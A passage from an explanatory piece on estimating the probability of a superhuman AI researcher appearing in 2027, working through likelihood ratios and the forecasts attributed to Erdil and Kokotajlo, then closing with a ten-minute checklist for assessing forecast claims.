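The figure for May is based on the assumption that the odds of success will keep growing as they did between March and October 2026, which would raise the success rate from 35% to about 66%. OpenAI warns that part of the earlier rise may be due to which tasks researchers chose to hand over, so a result slightly above or below that would mean little.

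A clear success in the repeat of Owen and Bye's test might justify a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a 35% estimate to 68%. The estimate should fall as time passes without a superhuman researcher appearing. If the 35% was spread evenly over 2027, it should be about 21% by the end of June. The fall should be smaller if a company might be hiding one, or if the reader expected one late in the year.

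Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects even more from AI that year, so success at either task wouldn't help us decide which of them is right about AI research.

### A checklist for ten minutes

1. Rewrite the claim with a threshold, a date and a judge.
2. Note any condition attached to it, and what a company could hide.
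3. Before using someone's probability, check that it answers the same question.
4. Choose a starting probability from the record of similar claims, then a second one by another method.
5. Take the best evidence on each side and ask how likely it would be if the claim were false.
6. Count reports that rely on the same data once.
7. Write down the range, the belief that moves it most, and a dated event that would change it.
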